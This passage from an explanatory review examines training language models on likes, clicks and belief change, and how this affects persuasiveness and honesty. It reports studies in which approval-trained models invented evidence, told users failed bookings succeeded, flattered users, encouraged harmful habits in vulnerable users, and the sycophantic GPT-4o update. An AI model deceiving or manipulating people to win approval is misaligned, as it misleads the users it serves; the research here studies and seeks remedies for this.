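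| Tweet rewriter, by Singh and colleagues | A model trained on likes | 92% chance of beating the untrained model |
| Climate comments, in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* | Likes on similar real comments | About 3.3 times the estimated likes |
| Simulated posts, by Coppolillo and colleagues | A formula | Close to the maximum in most networks |

The most impressive results are near the bottom. The comparisons differ too much for this pattern to be strong evidence, but we would expect it if models learn to exploit their judges, because real audiences are harder to exploit, partly because people can get bored.

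The human raters belong in the middle because people's stated preferences can differ from their behaviour. Someone may say they prefer a restrained headline and then click on the shocking one. The raters' opinions don't measure clicks, though they might be the better guide for a publisher that wants readers to trust it.

The live tests have a different weakness, because the comparison models were often small or old. AdLlama, for example, was compared with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A company choosing a system today would want to know whether training on click data works better than giving a current model a good prompt and a few past results. Jung and An's headline predictions suggest that it might, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 71.2% with ten similar solved examples, while the small model trained on clicks scored 86.5%. Finding out whether that advantage carries over to writing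 would take a live test with the same number of texts from each model and random assignment of readers to texts.

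## Whether learning to win reactions also changes minds

AdLlama got more people to click, but Meta didn't ask whether the ads had changed anyone's opinion. Training on clicks and likes could still make a model more persuasive, to the extent that messages that win reactions also tend to change minds.

### What a weak proxy is worth

Suppose a charity wants people to support a refundable deposit on plastic bottles. Its language model writes 12 drafts of a message, and the charity wants to send the one that would change people's beliefs the most. It can't measure that in advance, but it has a score that predicts likes, so it uses the score as a proxy for belief change.

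Let r be the correlation between the like score and belief change across drafts of this kind. Suppose that the two jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and count both in standard deviations from their averages. A draft whose like score is z standard deviations above average will then cause, on average, a belief change r × z standard deviations above average. The highest of 12 random draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. So if the charity sends the draft with the highest like score,

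expected gain = 1.63 × r standard deviations of belief change.

The table assumes that the drafts' effects on belief have a standard deviation of two points on a 100-point scale.

| Correlation between like score and belief change | Expected gain over a random draft (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 (perfect selection) | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.7 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the charity gets a fifth of the gain that perfect selection would give it. Writing more drafts doesn't help much, because it would need about 250 of them to gain as much as it would from choosing the better of two drafts with a perfect measure. Extreme selection also makes the normal distribution a worse assumption, because the drafts with the highest scores are often ones that the score overrates, like the headlines that overused "shocking".

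We don't have a good estimate of r for likes. The tweet-trained model from Singh and colleagues predicted people's final opinions fairly well, but it was also given their starting opinions, which could explain most of its success. The correlation could be negative on some subjects, if posts that please supporters put everyone else off. The correlation also has to hold among drafts written for the same purpose, because a like score might easily distinguish a celebrity's joke from a council notice and still be useless for choosing between 12 messages about bottles.

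### Training on changed minds

An alternative is to train the scoring model on belief change itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, as part of three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with one of 19 language models that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. A control group instead chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as cats or working from home.

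The researchers used conversations from the first experiment to train models in two ways. The first was to have models copy selected conversations. The researchers left out conversations with the weakest models and predicted each remaining person's final opinion from their starting opinion, age, politics and other details. They kept the quarter of conversations in which final opinions most exceeded the predictions, and fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of them.

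The second was a reward model. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations, cut off after each turn, and trained it to predict how much the person's beliefs would change by the end. In later conversations, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the person saw only the one with the highest score. The charity chose among its drafts in the same way, except that the score here predicts belief change instead of likes.

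The table shows how many points each version of two open models moved people, compared with the control group.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No training for persuasion | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| Copying successful conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model increased persuasion by 2.32 points, while copying added 0.26, which could easily be chance. With the reward model, the small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which shifted people's views by 8.6 points.

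The reward model helped commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 much less, adding an average of 0.63 points to effects that were already close to ten points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. The charity's formula also predicts a smaller gain in this case, because the gain is proportional to how much the drafts' effects vary.

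The gain is also proportional to r, the scorer's correlation with belief change. So a scorer trained on likes, with half the reward model's correlation, should have added a little over one point to the open models instead of 2.32. Nobody has run that comparison, although it would be the most direct test of whether engagement data makes a model persuasive.

Reactions did play a small part in training the reward model, which also had to predict whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs-up, what they would write next, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. Hackenburg and colleagues added these tasks to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely. They didn't test a reward model without the tasks, so we can't tell how much the tasks contributed. Still, reaction data may be a sensible supplement to data on belief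 change when the latter is expensive to collect.

### Facts beat stories

The researchers also randomly assigned the model one of several strategies in each conversation. The table compares each strategy's effect with that of a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Strategy | Difference in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Choosing freely among the strategies | +1.37 |
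| Debating | +1.26 |
| Saying what other people think or do | +0.04 |
| Telling stories | −0.02 |
| Appealing to the person's moral values | −0.78 |
| Listening and drawing out experiences ("deep canvassing") | −1.53 |

Some of these strategies might work better for a human than for an AI model. This is also only indirect evidence about emotional appeals, because none of the strategies was simply to make the person angry or sad.

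The most persuasive models also tended to make the most factual claims. Across the strategies they compared, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim went with 0.30 more points of persuasion. But the number of claims explains little of the reward model's effect. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for about 0.35 of its 2.32 points. It must also have learned to pick better replies in some other way, perhaps by choosing facts that suited the person or the moment.

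More persuasive versions were usually less accurate. Using the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points in the open models. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points and get 30% of its claims wrong, compared with 16% for the average combination.

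The false claims don't seem to be what changed people's minds. When the researchers told the larger Llama to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that tries to produce many facts quickly probably just gets more of them wrong. Copying successful conversations did little for persuasion but made the models almost five percentage points more accurate.

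These experiments also offer weak evidence that access to likes and replies doesn't give companies with social platforms, such as xAI, a big advantage in persuasion. xAI's Grok-3 moved people 9.05 points, while the March 2025 GPT-4o moved them 11.76, even though Grok-3 had probably used about 12 times as much computing power in pretraining. But differences in the later stages of training could easily hide any effect of engagement data. The two GPT-4o versions were probably the same size, yet their results differed by more than three points, apparently because OpenAI had changed those later stages. xAI also may not have used engagement data to train Grok-3.

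### Why two studies disagree about copying

Dalmiere and colleagues found almost the reverse. Copying helped, and learning from comparisons added nothing. They recruited 835 Americans to read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Washington, DC and whether to keep the penny. Some of the texts came from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers first made the base model compliant, then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from an Anthropic dataset, and finally trained it on their pairs of more and less successful arguments, a method known as preference optimisation.

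Fine-tuning on arguments increased the average change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, usually considered a small to moderate effect. Preference optimisation added 0.03. But with about 175 people in each group, the 95% interval for that second effect is roughly −0.18 to 0.24, so preference optimisation may have helped a fair amount without the study detecting it.

The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because their models were trained to imitate different things. Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned on arguments from the dataset without selecting the ones that had changed someone's mind. Their model learned to write arguments, which it evidently couldn't do well before, without any reaction labels. The models in the larger study could already argue well enough to move people by six to eight points, and training them to imitate the most successful conversations barely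 improved them. So neither study shows a gain from copying successful examples instead of ordinary ones.

One reason may be that a single person's change of opinion is a poor proxy for the quality of a conversation. People also change their minds because they were paying attention that day or hadn't thought about the issue before. The top quarter of a normal distribution averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If the correlation between one person's change of opinion and the quality of the conversation is 0.2, conversations selected from the top quarter are only 0.25 standard deviations better than average. A reward model can do better because it learns from all the conversations, including the failures, so much of the luck averages out.

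The same problem could explain why preference optimisation had so little effect. If each side of a pair reflects one reader's change of opinion, as the paper's formula suggests, then many arguments won because of who read them. The researchers point out that the pairs also came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so there may have been little left to learn.

The format might also matter. A good written argument can work on many readers, but a good reply in a conversation answers what a particular person just said. A model that copies the reply may use it on someone who said something else.

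The larger study deserves more weight for reasons besides its size. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't publish the plan for their smaller study in advance (preregister it), which they attribute to an oversight. They also found that GPT-4's texts had no more effect than neutral ones, even though the model was told to be persuasive and given details about each reader. In the British experiments, a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points. The American texts, or the way readers responded to them, must have been quite different.

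### How AI beat expert persuaders

If models persuade through information, they should have an advantage over people, who can't type hundreds of words in a second. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers told the AI models to focus on facts and offered most of the skilled human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them included four world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

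| Persuader | Change in opinion (points, compared with control) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

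To match the debaters, the researchers then made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write around 55 words instead of 294. Its lead over the coached debaters, about four points in that experiment, disappeared. The number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

This restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Other results suggest that the number of claims did. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers analyzed the numbers of claims and words together, the number of claims was more strongly related to persuasion. Restricting the AI also lowered people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as it lowered their enjoyment or their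 sense of being understood.

Counting only accurate claims explained less of the variation (75%), and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. It also isn't clear why more claims should help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the length itself as a sign of a strong case.

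None of this required training on engagement data. The models were ordinary commercial ones instructed to provide information. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive in a group that included Grok 4.20. Claude's developer, Anthropic, doesn't run a social platform, which is another weak hint that a developer doesn't need to own one to build a persuasive model.

The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, long enough to present many facts, while a tweet has room for only one or two. A model trained on likes for short posts therefore gets little practice at presenting many facts, which seems to matter most in these conversations. It wouldn't necessarily learn to leave facts out, though, since Tan and colleagues found that longer, more informative tweets tended to get more retweets.

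When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the research, won't let the team share most of the transcripts, partly for privacy and partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with changes in opinion to train persuasive models. By contrast, anyone can see like counts on most public posts.

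### When the reaction is a changed mind

Deltas on Reddit's Change My View forum are at least meant to record changed minds, but they are a rough measure. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that only the original poster's delta counts, and that a yes-or-no mark probably misses many smaller shifts. It also distinguishes reversing a position from revising it or merely conceding a good point, but a delta is the same mark in all three cases.

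Comments that earn deltas look fairly similar to what worked in the experiments. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compares the forum's most successful persuaders with equally active users who change fewer minds. The successful persuaders cited more outside evidence, wrote longer comments and went back and forth more with the other person. But they also used more moral reasoning, whereas appeals to moral values had made the AI models less persuasive.

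Predicting a delta from the text is hard. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell if a reply had changed the poster's view, using 1,600 exchanges from the forum, half of which had ended in a delta. The model was right 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It usually predicted no change, so it identified 69% of the failures but only 38% of the successes. The researchers ran the test to check whether the model had memorised the discussions and didn't train it for the task, so a model trained on deltas might do better.

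A University of Zurich team tried training on deltas. According to the team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI-run accounts posted comments on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three approaches, generated 16 possible replies to it, and had another model choose the best in a knockout tournament. They excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478.

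| Approach | Share of comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models that saw only the post | 17% |
| The same models, with inferred details about the poster | 18% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human comments on the forum | 3% |

Training on successful comments seems to have roughly halved the success rate. The comparison is imperfect because the general-purpose approach used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the fine-tuned model was GPT-4o alone. If the three groups were about equal in size, a gap this large between the first and third would arise by chance around 4% of the time. But fine-tuning could plausibly have caused the drop, because it teaches a model to write like its examples, and these were written by people, whose comments rarely earned deltas. GPT-4o may have learned human commenters' habits, such as making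 fewer points, along with whatever made some of their comments persuasive.

The AI accounts also collected more than 10,000 points of "comment karma", which comes from upvotes. Comparing each comment's upvotes with its deltas would give a rough estimate of the charity's r, at least for this forum, but the abstract reports only the total.

The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part and didn't know they were arguing with AI. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the forum doesn't allow AI-generated comments. In an apology quoted by the software developer Willison, the researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators replied that experimenting on people without their consent was unnecessary and wrong. The team decided not to publish the results, according to the technology news site The Decoder, so the short abstract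 is the main record of what it found.

### The case for emotion

A model trained on likes or angry reactions will probably learn to write more emotionally, and some evidence suggests that emotion can persuade people where facts don't.

In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025), people judged how convincing arguments were at different levels of emotional intensity, in English and German. The intensity made no difference to more than half of the judgments. When it did make a difference, it usually made the argument seem more convincing, especially in political debates. The tests measured how convincing people found the arguments, not whether they changed their opinions.

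Emotion may also make people less critical. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) found that people were worse at detecting fallacies after language models rewrote the arguments in more emotional language while keeping the faulty logic the same. An emotional message could therefore persuade someone who would have rejected a plain version, although someone can miss a fallacy and still reject the conclusion.

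The strongest evidence that emotional appeals persuade people comes from research on actions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions, such as one against facial recognition. Signing meant giving a name and email address on a separate page. In the second of two experiments, with 9,950 people, the models used one of eight strategies, such as arousing empathy and moral outrage with vivid imagery, or giving facts about the issue.

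Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting signatures. It raised the proportion of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points, and every other strategy raised it more. The emotional strategy beat facts by less than five points, since it ranked below a strategy that added 20.6. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

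The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment. These are too few conditions to rule out a moderate correlation. But if the true figure is close to these, the charity's problem applies to belief change as well. A reward model trained on opinions could be good at choosing messages that change minds but bad at choosing ones that get people to act. Clicks and shares are actions, so engagement data might predict some kinds of behaviour better than opinion data would.

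Some kinds of facts can also lead people to act. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation would achieve, and people gave about 15 pence more on average after talking to it than after talking to a fundraiser. They also rated Claude higher for stirring their emotions, so the facts may have worked partly by doing that. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people another bonus to donate from and could no longer detect an effect of either conversation.

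In the petition experiments, the AI affected opinion mainly among people who hadn't already supported the cause, but affected signing mainly among people who had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and mobilising them. Likes probably come mostly from supporters too, as they did for the angry post about the bus lane. A model trained on likes may therefore learn more about stirring up people who already agree than about convincing those who don't, and it could have political influence without changing many minds.

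## Falsehood and flattery learned from audience approval

The more persuasive political chatbots were usually less accurate, even when nobody had asked them to make things up. Training a model to win approval can also make it less accurate, because the training reinforces whatever wins approval, whether or not it is true.

Suppose a shop's model writes sales pitches for a phone case, and 2% of them call the case waterproof when it isn't. Customers see only the pitches, and they prefer a pitch with the false claim to an honest one 65% of the time. The shop pairs the pitches at random, keeps the winner of each pair and trains the model to write like the winners. If p is the share of pitches that contain the false claim, their share among the winners is

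p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.65

The first term covers pairs where both pitches contain the claim, and the second covers pairs where only one does and that pitch wins. One round raises the share from 2% to 2.6%. If the model copies the winners perfectly each time, ten rounds raise the share to 23%. The shop never asked the model to lie, and a true claim that customers liked as much would have spread at the same rate.

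### Three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried roughly one round of this with two open models of 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They simulated three markets, in which the models competed for sales, votes or likes:

1. The model read an Amazon product description, the biography of an American political candidate or a news article. It then wrote two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts, with instructions to stay faithful to the source.
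2. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each wrote down their thoughts about the two texts and chose one.
3. The researchers kept the text that the majority chose and trained the model on it.

They used 1,024 items per market for training and another 1,024 for testing. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, simply makes the winning text more probable. For each item, the penalty is

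loss₁ = −log p(winning text | source)

The second method, text feedback, adds the audience's thoughts:

loss₂ = loss₁ − λ × Σ log p(thoughts of audience member i | source, both texts)

The sum is over all 20 audience members, and λ, the weight of the extra task, is 1. The model learns both to write the winning text and to predict what each person thought of both texts. Comparing the two methods directly tests whether learning to predict reactions helps a model provoke them.

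The table shows how far each win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points, averaged over the two models.

| Market | Rejection fine-tuning against the original model | Text feedback against the original model | Text feedback against rejection fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.17 | 3.23 | 0.19 |
| Elections | 3.29 | 3.96 | 1.16 |
| Social media | 4.13 | 4.97 | 1.55 |

Learning to predict reactions seems to have helped only slightly. An advantage of 1.55 points means winning 51.55% of the time. Llama's posts did slightly worse with text feedback than without it. The average advantage was a little larger (1.2 to 2.2 points) when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city.

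The advantage mostly disappeared when the model being trained was GPT-4o-mini itself. With the original audience, text feedback scored 1.9 points below rejection fine-tuning in sales and 2.4 points below it in social media. One possible explanation is that other models learn GPT-4o-mini's preferences from the thoughts, while GPT-4o-mini doesn't need to. El and Zou also suggest that text feedback may train a model to write in the audience's style, which the audience then favours. Under either explanation, the benefit might not carry over to human readers.

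### Large percentages of small numbers

El and Zou also used GPT-4o to check the texts for five kinds of problem. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem before training, after rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and after text feedback (TFB).

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen RFT | Qwen TFB | Llama before | Llama RFT | Llama TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
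| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| "Disinformation" in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| "Disinformation" in posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Most of the rates rose. In the best-known result, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation increased by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training, even though its posts also became more popular.

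Another headline figure is a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, from 2.28% to 2.60% of Llama's pitches. GPT-4o checked each version three times. Two of the checks found 2.54% both before and after training, so the increase comes entirely from the other one. El and Zou set this figure beside a 6.3% increase in sales, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the increase in deception from text feedback. For elections, they similarly combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

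"Disinformation" here means any number that doesn't appear in the source, even if it is correct. The check would miss false statements without numbers. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. Populist phrases such as "the system is broken" aren't necessarily false either.

The problems also appeared less consistently with the second audience. Populist language still rose by an average of 19% relative to its original rate, and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

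False claims can't explain most of the models' success. Even if every additional Qwen post with an unsupported number had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only about three of the 7.5 points the model gained. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives 0.3 of 5.9 points. The models must have learned mostly other ways to please the audience, and become somewhat less accurate in the process.

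El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. Participants compared pitches Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 cases, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Each of the 38 participants judged about 24 pairs, but the statistical test treats the cases as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. The comparison also doesn't show whether people would have liked the false claims if they had known the truth.

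### Rewarding changed minds has the same problem

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model for changing beliefs instead of winning likes can also teach it to make things up. The researchers trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. A larger Qwen model played a juror who stated the probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The reward was the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any other supposed evidence as invented.

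Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised a stubborn juror's probability of conviction from 10% to 59%. After training, it raised it to 96%, but it also invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. By the end, nearly every trial contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73% when the model trained against a neutral juror. The trained models also invented more claims when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they hadn't trained on.

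False evidence was among the tactics most closely associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but so were honest tactics such as appeals to logic. The reward doesn't depend on whether a tactic is honest. People may be harder to fool than this juror, since making things up didn't help the larger Llama model persuade people in the British experiments.

The models weren't always lying, because they couldn't always tell that what they said was false. Wei and colleagues showed them invented claims and asked whether each was a fact about the case. The models made more mistakes as training progressed, and more in the middle of an argument than when they answered the question separately.

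Commercial pressure doesn't always increase dishonesty, though. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests customer service agents that could save their company money by denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund. It counts a false denial as a lie only if the model has already shown it knows the correct answer. Training on rewards that favoured the business didn't significantly increase the rate of lying, while training for honesty significantly lowered it. The contrast with the Old Bailey results suggests the details of the reward and the task matter a good deal.

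### Learning whom to flatter

Approval from users creates a further risk because a chatbot often knows something about the person it is talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It learned different tactics in different situations:

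- When a booking failed, users tended to give bad ratings if the model told them. They couldn't see the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as drug use, it learned to encourage them.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with their apparent views, however extreme.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. These users went on to have a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

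The researchers then made the therapy-like conversations more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Notes about these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model also learned to single them out when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

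We should expect this from the reward. Encouraging everyone would lose approval from 98% of users, and encouraging nobody would lose it from the other 2%, so the model gets the most approval by telling the two groups apart. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss the problem, and the model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

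All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so we can't tell from the experiment how often real feedback would have this effect. It does show that a small group of users can be enough to produce the effect, even if nearly everyone else gives sensible ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest real-world case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

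OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and likely made the problem worse. But it had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

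The usual safeguards did not catch the model's sycophancy. The automated tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. Asking users whether they like a model won't reveal that it is too flattering if they like flattery.

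People may not notice when a chatbot flatters them. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. Participants easily spotted obvious tactics such as false claims of authority, but often missed flattery and excessive politeness or saw them as normal. Some preferred manipulative replies they found comforting or entertaining.

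A more accurate reward model wouldn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences supply the reward, and traces sycophancy to those preferences rather than to mistakes in modelling them. If people prefer agreement, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will give it a higher reward.

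Meta had related problems when it trained its chatbot to earn heart emojis. Han and colleagues report that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

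### Companions that keep people talking

Companion apps, which offer AI friends and fictional characters, have an obvious reason to train on engagement. One of these apps, Chai, published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on literature because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations had made it dull. They then trained reward models on users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. Other versions used star ratings or whether the user had asked for a different reply. For each message, the chatbot wrote several replies and sent the one with the highest score.

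In randomised tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%. More training data helped. A small reward model trained on 24 million replies lengthened conversations by about 50%, although part of that gain came from giving the model more of each conversation as input.

Irvine and colleagues took longer conversations as a sign that people were enjoying themselves. They didn't report whether the replies had become more flattering or clingy, or whether users were better off. The choice of label probably matters. Meta's chatbot learned from hearts to say goodbye too often, whereas Chai's simplest reward would discourage goodbyes, because it counts a reply that ends the conversation as a failure. That reward would favour a character that asks one more question, and could also favour one that makes the user feel guilty about leaving.

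People may keep returning to a companion app because of the app's design rather than its model's training. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) describes apps that use ordinary game design to bring people back. For example, Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and Linky ranks its users on leaderboards. These features could work even if the model had never been trained on engagement data.

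### How well the remedies work

Telling a model which tactics to avoid has little lasting effect if those tactics still earn a higher reward. In the Old Bailey experiments, Wei and colleagues gave the models a list of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, which initially reduced the number of false or coercive tactics per trial by 6% to 14%. Training the models on clean examples before reinforcement learning reduced it by 16% to 45%. Both effects faded during reinforcement learning. Sometimes a model correctly identified a tactic as forbidden in its written reasoning and used it anyway.

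Training the models to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at spotting it, but they still used nearly as many bad tactics as before.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of false or coercive tactic that a judge model found in a trial. This penalty reduced the number of such tactics by 55% to 57%, and by 61% to 72% in models first trained on clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini. The penalty was more effective against coercion than against falsehood.

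It also made the models less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. When they were free to use any tactic, training increased the smaller model's effect on the juror by 76% and the larger model's by 132%. With penalties alone, training increased their effect by about 26%. With both penalties and clean examples, the increases were 31% for the smaller model and 49% for the larger one. The same judge model assigned the penalties and measured the improvement, so some of the reduction could come from tactics it failed to recognise.

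Williams and colleagues saw something like this when they tried to fix their chatbot. They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful advice in therapy-like conversations, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. But adding it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

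The most direct remedy is to penalise a model for leaving people with false beliefs. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a simulated seller who wants a buyer to view a house. The house has five features, and a model estimates what the buyer believes about each one before and after the conversation. The seller's "belief misalignment" is the change in the total distance between those beliefs and the truth, averaged over the seller's messages and rescaled to between 0 and 1. Across four kinds of conversation, this measure correlated more closely with people's ratings of deception (0.79) than a count of false statements did (0.61).

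| Version of Llama 8B | Belief misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning against misleading the buyer | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Reinforcement learning cut the deception measure by more than three-quarters but made the seller about a quarter less successful. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations removed about half of the deception and barely reduced the seller's success. Instructions to be truthful were again a weak substitute for training, since a much larger Llama model given them scored 0.75.

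This remedy requires developers to know the truth. They can list five facts about a house and check what the buyer believes about them. That is much harder to do for a political post or a conversation about someone's marriage, and flattery may not involve a false statement.

OpenAI can't rely on a list of facts for most of what people discuss with ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the withdrawn update, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if users seemed to like the model. Neither statement includes results for these changes. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better guide than a quick thumbs-up, because people have time to discover that a booking never went through or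 that advice was bad. But it still measures approval, and someone who never finds out that the chatbot misled them may stay satisfied.

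## What research on recommender systems shows

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts appear in a feed, learned from engagement data long before chatbots did. Researchers have therefore had time to study which posts these systems select and whether seeing those posts changes people's opinions.

### How a feed ranks posts

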